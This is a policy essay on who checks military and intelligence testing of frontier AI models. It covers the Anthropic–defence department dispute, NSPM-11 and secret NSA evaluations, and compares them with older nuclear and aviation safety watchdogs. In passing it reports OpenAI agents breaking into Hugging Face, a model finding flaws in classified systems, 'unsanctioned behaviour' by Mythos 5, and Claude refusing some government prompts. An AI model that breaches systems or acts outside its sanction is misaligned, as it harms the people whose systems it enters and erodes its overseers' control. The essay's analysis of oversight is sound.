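Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The contract prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

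In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US defence department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous killing. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

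The department argued that it, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. According to WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, supported the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objected that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over its lawful uses.

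Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that a promise to obey the law offered limited protection against surveillance, because existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

If the department did not want to do either of the prohibited things, accepting the limits would have restricted it little in the short term. Its assurance that it did not want to do them also gave Anthropic less reason to insist on the limits. The disagreement was mainly about future uses and who would decide on them.

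Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government had until then normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is too dangerous to use and the second that national defence needs its model.

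Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day the President told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The department issued its formal determination on 3 March. Three days later its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). More than six months after that order, the department was still moving classified work off Claude.

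### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because the department had relied on two laws. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, one covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

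In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March. Her ruling explicitly left the department free to choose another supplier (Lin, 2026). She wrote that the department could simply have stopped using Claude if it was worried about the chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, called her decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

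On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The department had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivering it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had become hostile to it in the press. The judge's order describes this as unlawful retaliation against free speech. She also noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, at one stage telling it they were "very close", and that the government was discussing work with the company on Mythos.

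On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the 2018 law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by its contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, because the law concerns only what a supplier does.

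*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, sets out the facts that persuaded the majority. Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send the department an update, and Claude had refused some government requests, though Anthropic had resolved those problems. The majority also disagreed with Judge Lin about the motive, concluding that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term and not for its public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

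Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the broader ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic remains blocked.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel decisions that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. There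 was no sign of a decision by early December.

Michael hasn't changed his view. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits described in the California ruling.

There are several signs that the department used the adverse finding as leverage. Hegseth announced the finding before the department had made it and offered to drop it in exchange for a contract term. Judge Lin found that the government's whole justification was in a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three measures she was reviewing. The appeals court's ruling is a reason for caution, because it means the department had at least one lawful ground for excluding Claude. But a ministry can have a legitimate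 worry and also be trying to force a concession, and it cannot easily separate the two when it is both customer and judge.

### NSPM-11

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, while both cases were still in court. It governs AI in the defence department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role.

The memorandum's first aim is faster adoption. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models widely available to national security staff "without delay". They had 120 days, until early October, to revise their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers.

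They must also make sure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines a system as steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue chosen objectives, and controllable if they can monitor and correct it. The defence secretary, acting through the NSA Director, and the Director of National Intelligence had the same 120 days to send two White House advisers standard methods for testing AI. The NSA therefore helps write the tests for models that it and the rest of its department use. The memorandum does not explain what an official should do if thorough testing would delay adoption.

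Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that their missions depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is sensible, because a ship's crew shouldn't lose its software in combat after a supplier changes its mind. But it also removes a safeguard, because a developer that finds a serious flaw in a deployed model can warn the department but can't withdraw the model or send a major repair until the government agrees.

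Claude Gov seems to have met the technical part of this rule, since Anthropic couldn't reach a deployed copy. It is less clear whether a contractual limit also counts as an ability to prevent use. The memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "any lawful use".

Suppliers have to take that uncertainty seriously because of the termination rule. As far as the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. The memorandum uses the word "shall", although MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* describes termination as optional. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing, and must report each one to two of the President's advisers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026)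 predicts that the memorandum's aims will become contract requirements. A developer considering a new safeguard in a military model would have to ask whether officials might count it as part of a pattern of obstruction.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for preventing it, but it doesn't give any outside body the job of checking them.

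### Could the department judge Anthropic's models?

The department could produce a believable result on a narrow question, such as how often a new Claude model completes a simulated attack on a company's network. AISI runs similar tests, so a large difference would be noticeable if both published their results. The department's engineers also have no obvious reason to care about a contract dispute.

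Its wider judgements would be much harder to believe. Michael negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum that justified the designation, and now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. There is no public evidence that he directs the NSA's tests, but he and the NSA both answer to Hegseth. Favourable results for Anthropic's competitors would also raise doubts, because the department needs those companies to replace Claude.

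A deeper problem is that even honest testers could judge the same refusal differently. AISI treats a model's refusal to carry out a dangerous request as a safeguard, whereas the department argued successfully in Washington that restrictions trained into Claude were a security risk. One tester could therefore record a success where another recorded a fault. A department that wants a model to obey every lawful order isn't well placed to decide how strong a developer's safeguards should be for everyone else.

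### How a ministry checks its own AI

The British Ministry of Defence published the main directive governing its own AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a rulebook that applies across the armed forces and the ministry. This one puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Staff must apply them throughout a system's life, from the first plans to its use in the field.

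The ministry's main organisations, such as the Army and the Royal Navy, each need a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for making sure that the organisation's AI follows the principles. Naming one officer prevents a common failure in large organisations, where engineers and lawyers each assume that the other group has approved a system. It also puts the decision close to people who understand how the system will be used.

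A Responsible AI Senior Officer belongs to the organisation that wants to use the system, so the officer isn't an independent overseer. JSP 936 is internal policy, which the ministry can change without asking Parliament, and it gives the officers no power over developers. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office has stronger legal protection, but it also examines systems that its own department is buying.

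### A military system and a developer's model

Suppose the Army buys a tool for translating intercepted radio messages, which the supplier has built on a frontier model. Testers can assure the tool by showing that it is good enough for that job, but overseeing the model's developer requires examining what the model could do, whoever uses it.

| | Assuring the Army's tool | Overseeing the developer's model |
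|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | The model together with the Army's data, software and operators | The model, its safeguards and the developer's handling of it |
| A typical question | Does the tool confuse "retreat" with "attack" when reception is poor? | Can the model help an untrained person to make a pathogen? |
| Who might suffer | Soldiers, and civilians near the fighting | Anyone whom any user of the model could harm |
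| What can follow | The Army restricts, repairs or rejects the tool | The developer strengthens its safeguards or delays the release |

The Army's testers could do excellent work without ever asking about pathogens, because the translators don't use the tool for biology. They would also have no reason to check whether the developer protects the model's weights from theft.

The timing also differs, because the Army can assure a tool only when it has a use for it in mind. JSP 936 would therefore have given nobody a reason to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face.

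Assurance can still help an overseer if the ministry shares what it learns. Military users will use a model for unusual tasks under great pressure, and their fault reports could reveal problems that a laboratory would miss.

### A demanding customer

A defence ministry has strong reasons to want honest tests. Soldiers may die if a model misreads a message, and an enemy that finds a flaw will exploit it. The ministry can also run its own tests and refuse to buy, which most customers can't do with a frontier model. A ministry with several suppliers loses less by finding fault with one model, because it can switch to another. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. NSPM-11 encourages this kind of competition.

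That is a good answer to the fear that a ministry will knowingly accept a model that doesn't work, but it is less reassuring about models that work well. A model that could track every American's movements without error would be reliable, steerable and controllable in the memorandum's sense. The public may want to limit that use even if every operator is competent, and the ministry's interest in performance wouldn't lead it to set such a limit.

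Customers and the public can also disagree about what counts as a fault. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and the government's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against Anthropic. The agency had a legitimate need for answers that a stranger typing the same prompts might lack, so answering could be right for a trusted customer but wrong for the general public.

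A ministry also has little reason to pay for safety that benefits only other people. It uses its own versions of frontier models, so it can have a flaw fixed in those and left in the public version. If the NSA found a way to bypass a model's safeguards, it could protect the copies on military networks and keep the method for use against foreign governments that rely on the same model. Hospitals and banks using the commercial version would still have the flaw and might not know about it.

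## Who can check test results that are secret?

If the NSA finds a dangerous ability in a model and classifies the finding, only people with permission to read the file can check it. In the United States, that takes a security clearance and a "need to know", which means a work reason to see that particular document. A Commerce Department official with a top secret clearance may still not be allowed to read an NSA test.

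Officials can classify a test's method, the model's score, and the threshold used to make a decision based on that score. A developer that doesn't know which tasks its model completed will struggle to reproduce the dangerous behaviour or fix it. If it doesn't know the threshold either, it can't tell whether the NSA has made a mistake. Under Executive Order 14409, the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn the result. Breaking Defense points out that a developer can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of the assessment.

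Keeping test results secret deprives other governments of warnings about a model's flaws. British hospitals may use the same model as American ones, but Britain's AISI can't act on a flaw the US hasn't told it about. Allied intelligence services do share secrets, but usually on condition that the recipient doesn't pass them on, so a warning shared this way would be little use to a hospital. Scientists without clearance also can't repeat the test or check it for errors.

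The public may not even learn that a test took place. CBS News reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release a review's results or say whether they took part. The public knows about OpenAI's submission of GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it in September. He called the process "productive" but did not say what the reviewers found.

### One model, several scores

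In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, told a hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An anonymous official gave a milder account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), saying that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems and that it had identified vulnerabilities within hours. That didn't mean it could exploit them as quickly. The NSA declined to comment.

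Finding a security flaw is much easier than using it to break in, and a tester could count either as a success for the model. If accounts of a secret test conflict, outsiders can't tell which is right because they have neither the results nor the scoring rule.

A score also depends on how hard the testers try and which figure they report. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated intrusion in two of ten attempts. A tester could report that as a 20% success rate, or as an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), if the true rate is 20% and the attempts are independent. Ten attempts also leave the true rate very uncertain, since two successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with anything from about 3% to 56%. More time, better tools or weaker safeguards could all raise the score, so readers need to know the method to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model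 or a hurried tester.

Experts can also write bad scoring rules. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) examined widely used tests of AI agents. On one set of airline customer-service tasks, a program that did nothing scored 38%, because the test sometimes accepted an empty answer as correct. Another test, CVE-Bench, which some of the researchers had built, measures whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. The researchers' corrections reduced its overestimate of the agents' performance by 33%. They could find these faults because the tasks and scoring code were public. A small group of cleared officials would have to find any similar fault in the NSA's benchmark.

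Mistakes in a model's favour are less likely to come to light than mistakes against it. A developer that hears of an unfairly bad result will complain, but neither the developer nor a ministry that wants to use the model has a reason to complain about a result that wrongly clears it. Outside checking therefore matters most when the result is reassuring.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the defence department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The assessors would have a good chance of catching a scoring error, but they would be less well placed to challenge the department over a model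 it wanted, because they work for it under contract.

### What has to stay secret

There are good reasons never to publish weapons data, unfixed flaws, or the steps of a working attack. The test questions need protection too.

A government can keep all of that secret and still publish which risks it tested for, how many attempts the model had, which tools the model could use and whether its safeguards were on. It could also publish whether the model passed and whether any of the testers disagreed with the conclusion. AISI already publishes much of this. Its figures for GPT-5.5 include the number of steps and attempts but don't reveal how to carry out the intrusion. A record of dissent would be particularly useful because a parliamentary committee could use it to decide where to start asking questions, and it needn't contain any technical detail.

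Announcing only whether a model passed or failed would still reveal some information. If the NSA named the models that crossed its threshold, outsiders could estimate the threshold by comparing those models' scores on public tests with the scores of models that fell just short. Thieves would also learn which models were most worth stealing, but companies already reveal this themselves, as when OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber. The government could reasonably delay an announcement while its partners repaired their systems, but a permanent ban on announcing results is harder to justify.

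### A lawsuit over 60 pages

The American government has so far claimed much more secrecy than this. In August 2026, Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the voluntary framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

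On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that the government had to supply. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as its record on the legal authority for the scheme. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

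The government claimed that it couldn't separate out any passage for release. This is surprising in the case of the framework, because the executive order already makes public the 30-day period and the role of trusted partners. The government withheld the partners' names on the grounds that they came from companies' confidential customer lists, a reason that is partly commercial and unrelated to test design.

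A judge can read the records in private and order their release, but American judges usually defer to officials on what would harm national security. The Justice Department's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a case in which the "driving inquiry" was whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. Asking the same question about the framework would help a judge decide whether it was safe to publish, but not whether the tests were any good. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by early November.

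Developers can't easily get a court to examine a result either. The White House order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A company contesting a "covered" label would have to sue under another law, as Anthropic did when the defence department called it a supply chain risk.

### Who else can open the file

Several other bodies have some legal right to look inside a defence or intelligence ministry.

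| Body | Legal reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence committees | Agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities | Members can't freely disclose what they learn |
| US congressional armed services committees | The defence department's programmes and budget | The department controls day-to-day access to secret files |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor | Most federal programmes, often at a committee's request | Can't sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence |
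| US inspectors general, at the defence department and the NSA | Files and staff inside their own organisations | The defence secretary can stop the department's inspector general on national security grounds, but must tell Congress |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) | MI5, MI6, GCHQ and parts of three departments | Can't compel witnesses; ministers can withhold material |
| UK House of Commons Defence Committee | The Ministry of Defence | No right to secret papers |
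| UK National Audit Office | Spending by departments and agencies | Can't question the merits of a policy |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Agencies' use of surveillance powers | Would reach a model test only if it involved those powers |

None of these bodies is publicly known to have opened a full inquiry into how its own government tests frontier models. The executive order doesn't require reports to Congress or a GAO audit. Inspectors general can start investigations unprompted, but the President can dismiss them. In January 2025 he dismissed the defence department's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

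### Congress's questions

Members of Congress have mostly asked questions by letter. Some asked why CAISI had stopped publishing, and in October two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on the secret framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Members of the minority party can't normally force an answer. Democrats will gain that power in January 2027, when they take control of both chambers and can issue subpoenas as committee chairs.

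The most forceful inquiries have targeted a developer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the company, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked it to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Neither action would show whether the government's own tests had missed anything.

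The intelligence committees are best placed to check secret test results, because they can question the NSA in secret. But their legal right to information covers "intelligence activities", and an agency could argue that testing a commercial product for a voluntary scheme isn't one. Even when a committee member is well informed, little may reach the public. Warner could repeat one alarming sentence about Mythos in an open hearing, but not the evidence that would have shown what it meant.

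The committees also have interests of their own. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* reports that the House committee's intelligence bill for the 2027 fiscal year would expand the NSA's AI centre and give it a basis in law. The bill would also greatly increase spending on frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations, so the members who would examine the NSA's tests would also be paying for agencies to use more of the models. It would at least bar agencies from hiding financial information from the committees. JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act* reports that the Senate committee's version would expand oversight of how intelligence agencies use AI. That oversight could expose a model that fails in service, but neither article mentions an outside check on the benchmark.

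### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

It isn't clear that Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which can read secret files, oversees AISI. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists seven organisations that it oversees. They include GCHQ but only two Cabinet Office units, both of which deal with intelligence and national security. The ISC could ask GCHQ how its cyber security centre had helped with a test, but it may have no right to see AISI's records of the same test. The Commons science committee can question AISI but has no right to see the secret part of a test. There may therefore be nobody in Parliament who can see the whole of a joint evaluation.

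The ISC's members come from both Houses. Civil Service World's *Security watchdogs take aim at Cabinet Office* says the committee differs from an ordinary select committee because its members routinely see highly classified material and, in return, are bound by the Official Secrets Act. Its recent inquiries have covered China, Iran, international partnerships and cloud technology.

The Intelligence and Security Committee has complained for years that it isn't independent of the government it oversees. In May 2025 it described an "oversight crisis" caused by the Cabinet Office's interference in the committee's office. The Cabinet Office controlled the committee's staff and money, even though the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office. The committee argued that a watchdog shouldn't belong to, or depend on, a department it has to scrutinise (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025).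 In the Commons, the Conservative spokesman Richard Holden raised the committee's complaint that about £3 billion of annual spending had "no oversight capability" (Westminster Brief, *Intelligence and Security Committee*).

The government has since given way on resources. In its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (December 2025), the Intelligence and Security Committee confirmed that it could recruit more staff to end its "acute understaffing", but it still considered its governance and remit inadequate. Sir Julian Lewis, a former chair of the committee, raised the Cabinet Office's "dominant role" in the Commons two months later (Lewis, *Cabinet Office*, 2026). In April 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told MPs that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase in budget and resources that the committee had requested (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*,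 2026).

Adding staff won't settle who controls them. According to Parallel Parliament, an MP asked in May whether the increase would pay for legal advice independent of the government's own lawyers, and a minister declined to comment. It also reports that when another MP asked for a power to summon witnesses earlier in the spring, Jarvis replied that the Justice and Security Act 2013 was designed to give the committee the access it needed.

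The dispute has mattered more for AI since AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. If the ISC won the right to examine AISI's secret tests, it would be investigating the same department that has controlled its staff and money.

British courts can help outsiders even less than American ones. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not cover GCHQ, and it gives other public bodies an absolute exemption for information that GCHQ supplied. If GCHQ's cyber security centre contributed a technique to one of AISI's tests, AISI could refuse to release that part without showing that publication would do harm.

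### Candour and concealment

Officials can argue that secrecy makes developers more open with them. A company has less to fear from handing over an unreleased model or admitting a fault if it knows its rivals will never see the records. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies joining the American scheme may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Few companies would answer such questions in public.

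This is a strong argument for protecting what a company hands over, but a weaker one for hiding the conclusions. Developers still let AISI switch off their filters, even though it publishes unflattering findings about them. OpenAI gave it Astra after AISI had published its account of Mythos 5's unsanctioned behaviour. Outsiders can't know what the companies would have told AISI if it published nothing, so secrecy may still bring some extra candour, though the NSA hasn't offered evidence that it does.

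Secrecy also gives a ministry an easy way to hide a finding. American classification rules forbid officials to classify information to conceal mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but someone has to read the information to know whether officials have broken the rule. In a British example from outside AI, the ISC's report on Russian interference in British politics was due in March 2019 but didn't appear until after the general election that December. The Institute for Government writes that the delay seemed to be about the committee's conclusions, not about protecting secrets. The report eventually came out because a committee knew it existed and that committee's successor published it.

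Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a less suspicious explanation for the American secrecy: the government doesn't yet have much to hide. On this view, private companies know far more about AI safety, and the reviews mainly give the government a head start on using and defending against new models. That may well be true, but if the tests are rudimentary, legislators need to know so that they don't rely on them.

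A ministry that withholds test results from cleared legislators or auditors needs a reason other than encouraging developers to be candid. Developers fear that competitors, customers and attackers will learn their secrets, and an intelligence committee that reads the file in closed session is not one of those groups.

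## What do older watchdogs inside defence and security ministries show?

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies judged their own dangerous equipment long before AI. Some governments put a watchdog inside the ministry, and others just outside it. The table lists five arrangements that partly resemble an AI safety unit inside a security ministry. All are American or British, and several are well known mainly because something went wrong, so they aren't a representative sample.

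| Watchdog | Place in government | What it watches | Strongest formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (US, 1988) | Outside the Energy Department | Plants and laboratories that serve the nuclear arsenal | Recommendations that the energy secretary must answer in public |
| Military Aviation Authority (UK, 2010) | Inside the Ministry of Defence | Military aircraft and the organisations that fly and repair them | Giving, refusing and withdrawing approvals |
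| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (US, 1983) | Inside the defence department | New weapons | A report on test results before full production |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process (US, charter published in 2017) | A committee of agencies, with the NSA as its secretariat | Software flaws that agencies discover | Deciding whether to tell the manufacturer |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK, 2016) | Inside GCHQ | The security of public and private networks | Expert advice |

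### Reactors and bomb factories

The US Atomic Energy Commission was already making the country's nuclear weapons in 1954, when Congress let private companies own reactors. The new law also required the commission to encourage this industry and decide whether each plant was safe.

The duty to promote nuclear power affected what the commission told the public. In the mid-1960s its researchers updated a 1957 estimate of how many people a severe reactor accident could kill. The new figures were much worse, and the commission didn't publish them. Outsiders obtained the papers only in 1973. By then the commission had also lost credibility at long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, where some of its own experts doubted the evidence that the systems would work.

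The 1974 law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission transferred regulation of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote them. But many of the regulator's staff came from the old commission and kept their old habits. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter's inquiry found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator.

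The weapons plants went to a research agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The same organisation therefore still ran the plants and judged their safety, mostly in secret. Congress had removed this conflict of interest only on the civilian side. The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap by exempting purely military systems.

Congress created an outside watchdog for the weapons plants only after another 14 years and a series of revelations about contamination and neglect. Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, attributes the decision to growing concern about how well the department protected workers and the public. Even then, the energy secretary remained both "operator and regulator" of the plants, and the new Board only advised.

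### A watchdog that can't raise a quorum

The U.S. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has stronger formal protection from industry and the Energy Department than any body that tests AI. The U.S. Code's *Establishment* section requires its five members to be nuclear safety experts, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may work for the department or its contractors or have a significant financial relationship with them. The EU's rules for outside model testers don't ban comparable ties.

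The Board can publish recommendations but can't order a plant to close. The energy secretary has to accept or reject each recommendation in public, normally within 45 days. If the secretary rejects it and the Board insists, the secretary must explain the final decision to Congress. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* confirms that the department is free to disregard the advice. The U.S. Code also requires the Board to consider whether its proposals are technically and economically feasible, which makes them harder to dismiss as ignoring cost.

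This arrangement can produce real changes. In 2009 the Board recommended urgent work at PF-4, the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, because an earthquake could start a fire and release plutonium. The department accepted the recommendation and began to reduce the danger. But the Board could not control how quickly the department acted. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes another report on the facility's safety that the Board sent to the department in October 2025.

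In May 2018 the department issued an order narrowing what its staff and contractors had to give the Board. The order excluded some lower-hazard facilities and let officials withhold documents about decisions they hadn't yet made. The Board objected, and in December 2019 Congress amended the law. The Board's right to "ready access" became a right to "prompt and unfettered access", whatever hazard category the secretary assigns to a facility. The dispute lasted more than a year and a half, even though the Board had a statute, a staff and allies in Congress. A testing body with only a cooperation agreement would have had a much weaker basis for challenging such an order.

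The Board currently has too few members for a quorum, which requires three. It also had no quorum from October 2023 until Patricia Lee joined in 2024. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), it lost its quorum again when its chair retired in January 2025. The acting chair, Thomas Summers, finished his second term that October, and Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Lee was then the only member left.

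Congress had tried to prevent this. Members may stay on after their terms end if leaving would cost the Board its quorum, but the Board had already lost its quorum before Summers left. The chair may also use the Board's powers without a quorum for up to a year, provided that another member agrees to each recommendation or investigation. The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that the Board would lose its ability to make formal recommendations by January. On a strict reading of the law, it lost that ability as soon as Summers left, because there was no other member to agree with Lee.

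The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Press Releases* announced no new member through April 2026. Its staff could still inspect plants and write reports, but could not issue the formal recommendations that oblige the energy secretary to reply.

A president can therefore disable an inconvenient watchdog without dismissing anyone, by leaving its posts vacant. There is no public evidence that this was the motive here, and the Board had lacked full membership since before the Covid pandemic, under presidents of both parties. The law requires the President to nominate a replacement within 180 days or explain the delay to a Senate committee, but sets no penalty for doing neither. A vacancy can matter as much as a dismissal for the test about the head's post.

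### The Nimrod and the price of savings

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. In 2008 a coroner concluded that the Nimrod had never been airworthy and called on the Ministry of Defence to ground the fleet, but a defence minister refused. At that time the ministry operated the aircraft, bought its maintenance and decided whether it was safe to fly.

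The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. Much of his criticism concerned the aircraft's safety case, a document that should set out the evidence that a machine is safe enough for its job. The ministry had paid the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to produce it in 2004 and 2005, but it missed obvious risks. In a speech that the UK Judiciary published as *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave described "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe".

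The Independent quotes his finding that BAE Systems "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazard". He also held the ministry substantially responsible, because it had failed in its own duty to make sure the fleet was safe. The ministry, which did not want bad news, had bought a reassuring document from a company that wanted to finish the contract.

Haddon-Cave traced this partly to money. After a 1998 defence review, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. According to The Nimrod Review, reorganisation and financial targets distracted people from airworthiness and weakened the system meant to protect it. This could happen without anyone ordering an engineer to ignore a danger, because managers rewarded savings they could count and the extra risk went unseen until the fire.

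### Regulating from inside the ministry

In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs that he would create a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) began work in 2010. It writes the rules for military flying, inspects the people who must follow them and approves the organisations that design and maintain aircraft. Its rules make named senior officers personally responsible for the safety of each fleet. In 2015 the ministry placed the MAA in a new Defence Safety Authority, together with the accident investigators and the regulators for ships, land vehicles, explosives and other hazards.

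The Defence Safety Authority and the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) both belong to the UK Ministry of Defence. The Defence Safety Authority works under a charter from the defence secretary, so ministers could weaken it without asking Parliament. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's purchasing arm, still describes the MAA as providing independent regulation, because the people who operate and buy the aircraft don't run the regulator.

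Unlike the American nuclear board, the MAA can withhold approval that a new aircraft needs, and commanders can't override it by writing a letter explaining why they disagree. The Army's Watchkeeper drone was due in service around 2010, but the MAA didn't certify its design until October 2013, and general military flying began only in 2014. Technical problems also contributed to the delay, but the Army had to wait for approval while it was fighting in Afghanistan.

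Safety rules have also stopped aircraft that were already flying. In April 2014 the RAF grounded all the Air Cadets' gliders because it couldn't be sure they were airworthy. Some returned years later, but most of the motor gliders never did. This is evidence that the new system could ground a whole fleet, although the RAF made the decision, and the gliders were used to train teenagers and had no combat role. It is much harder to find public evidence that the MAA has grounded a front-line fleet against commanders' wishes.

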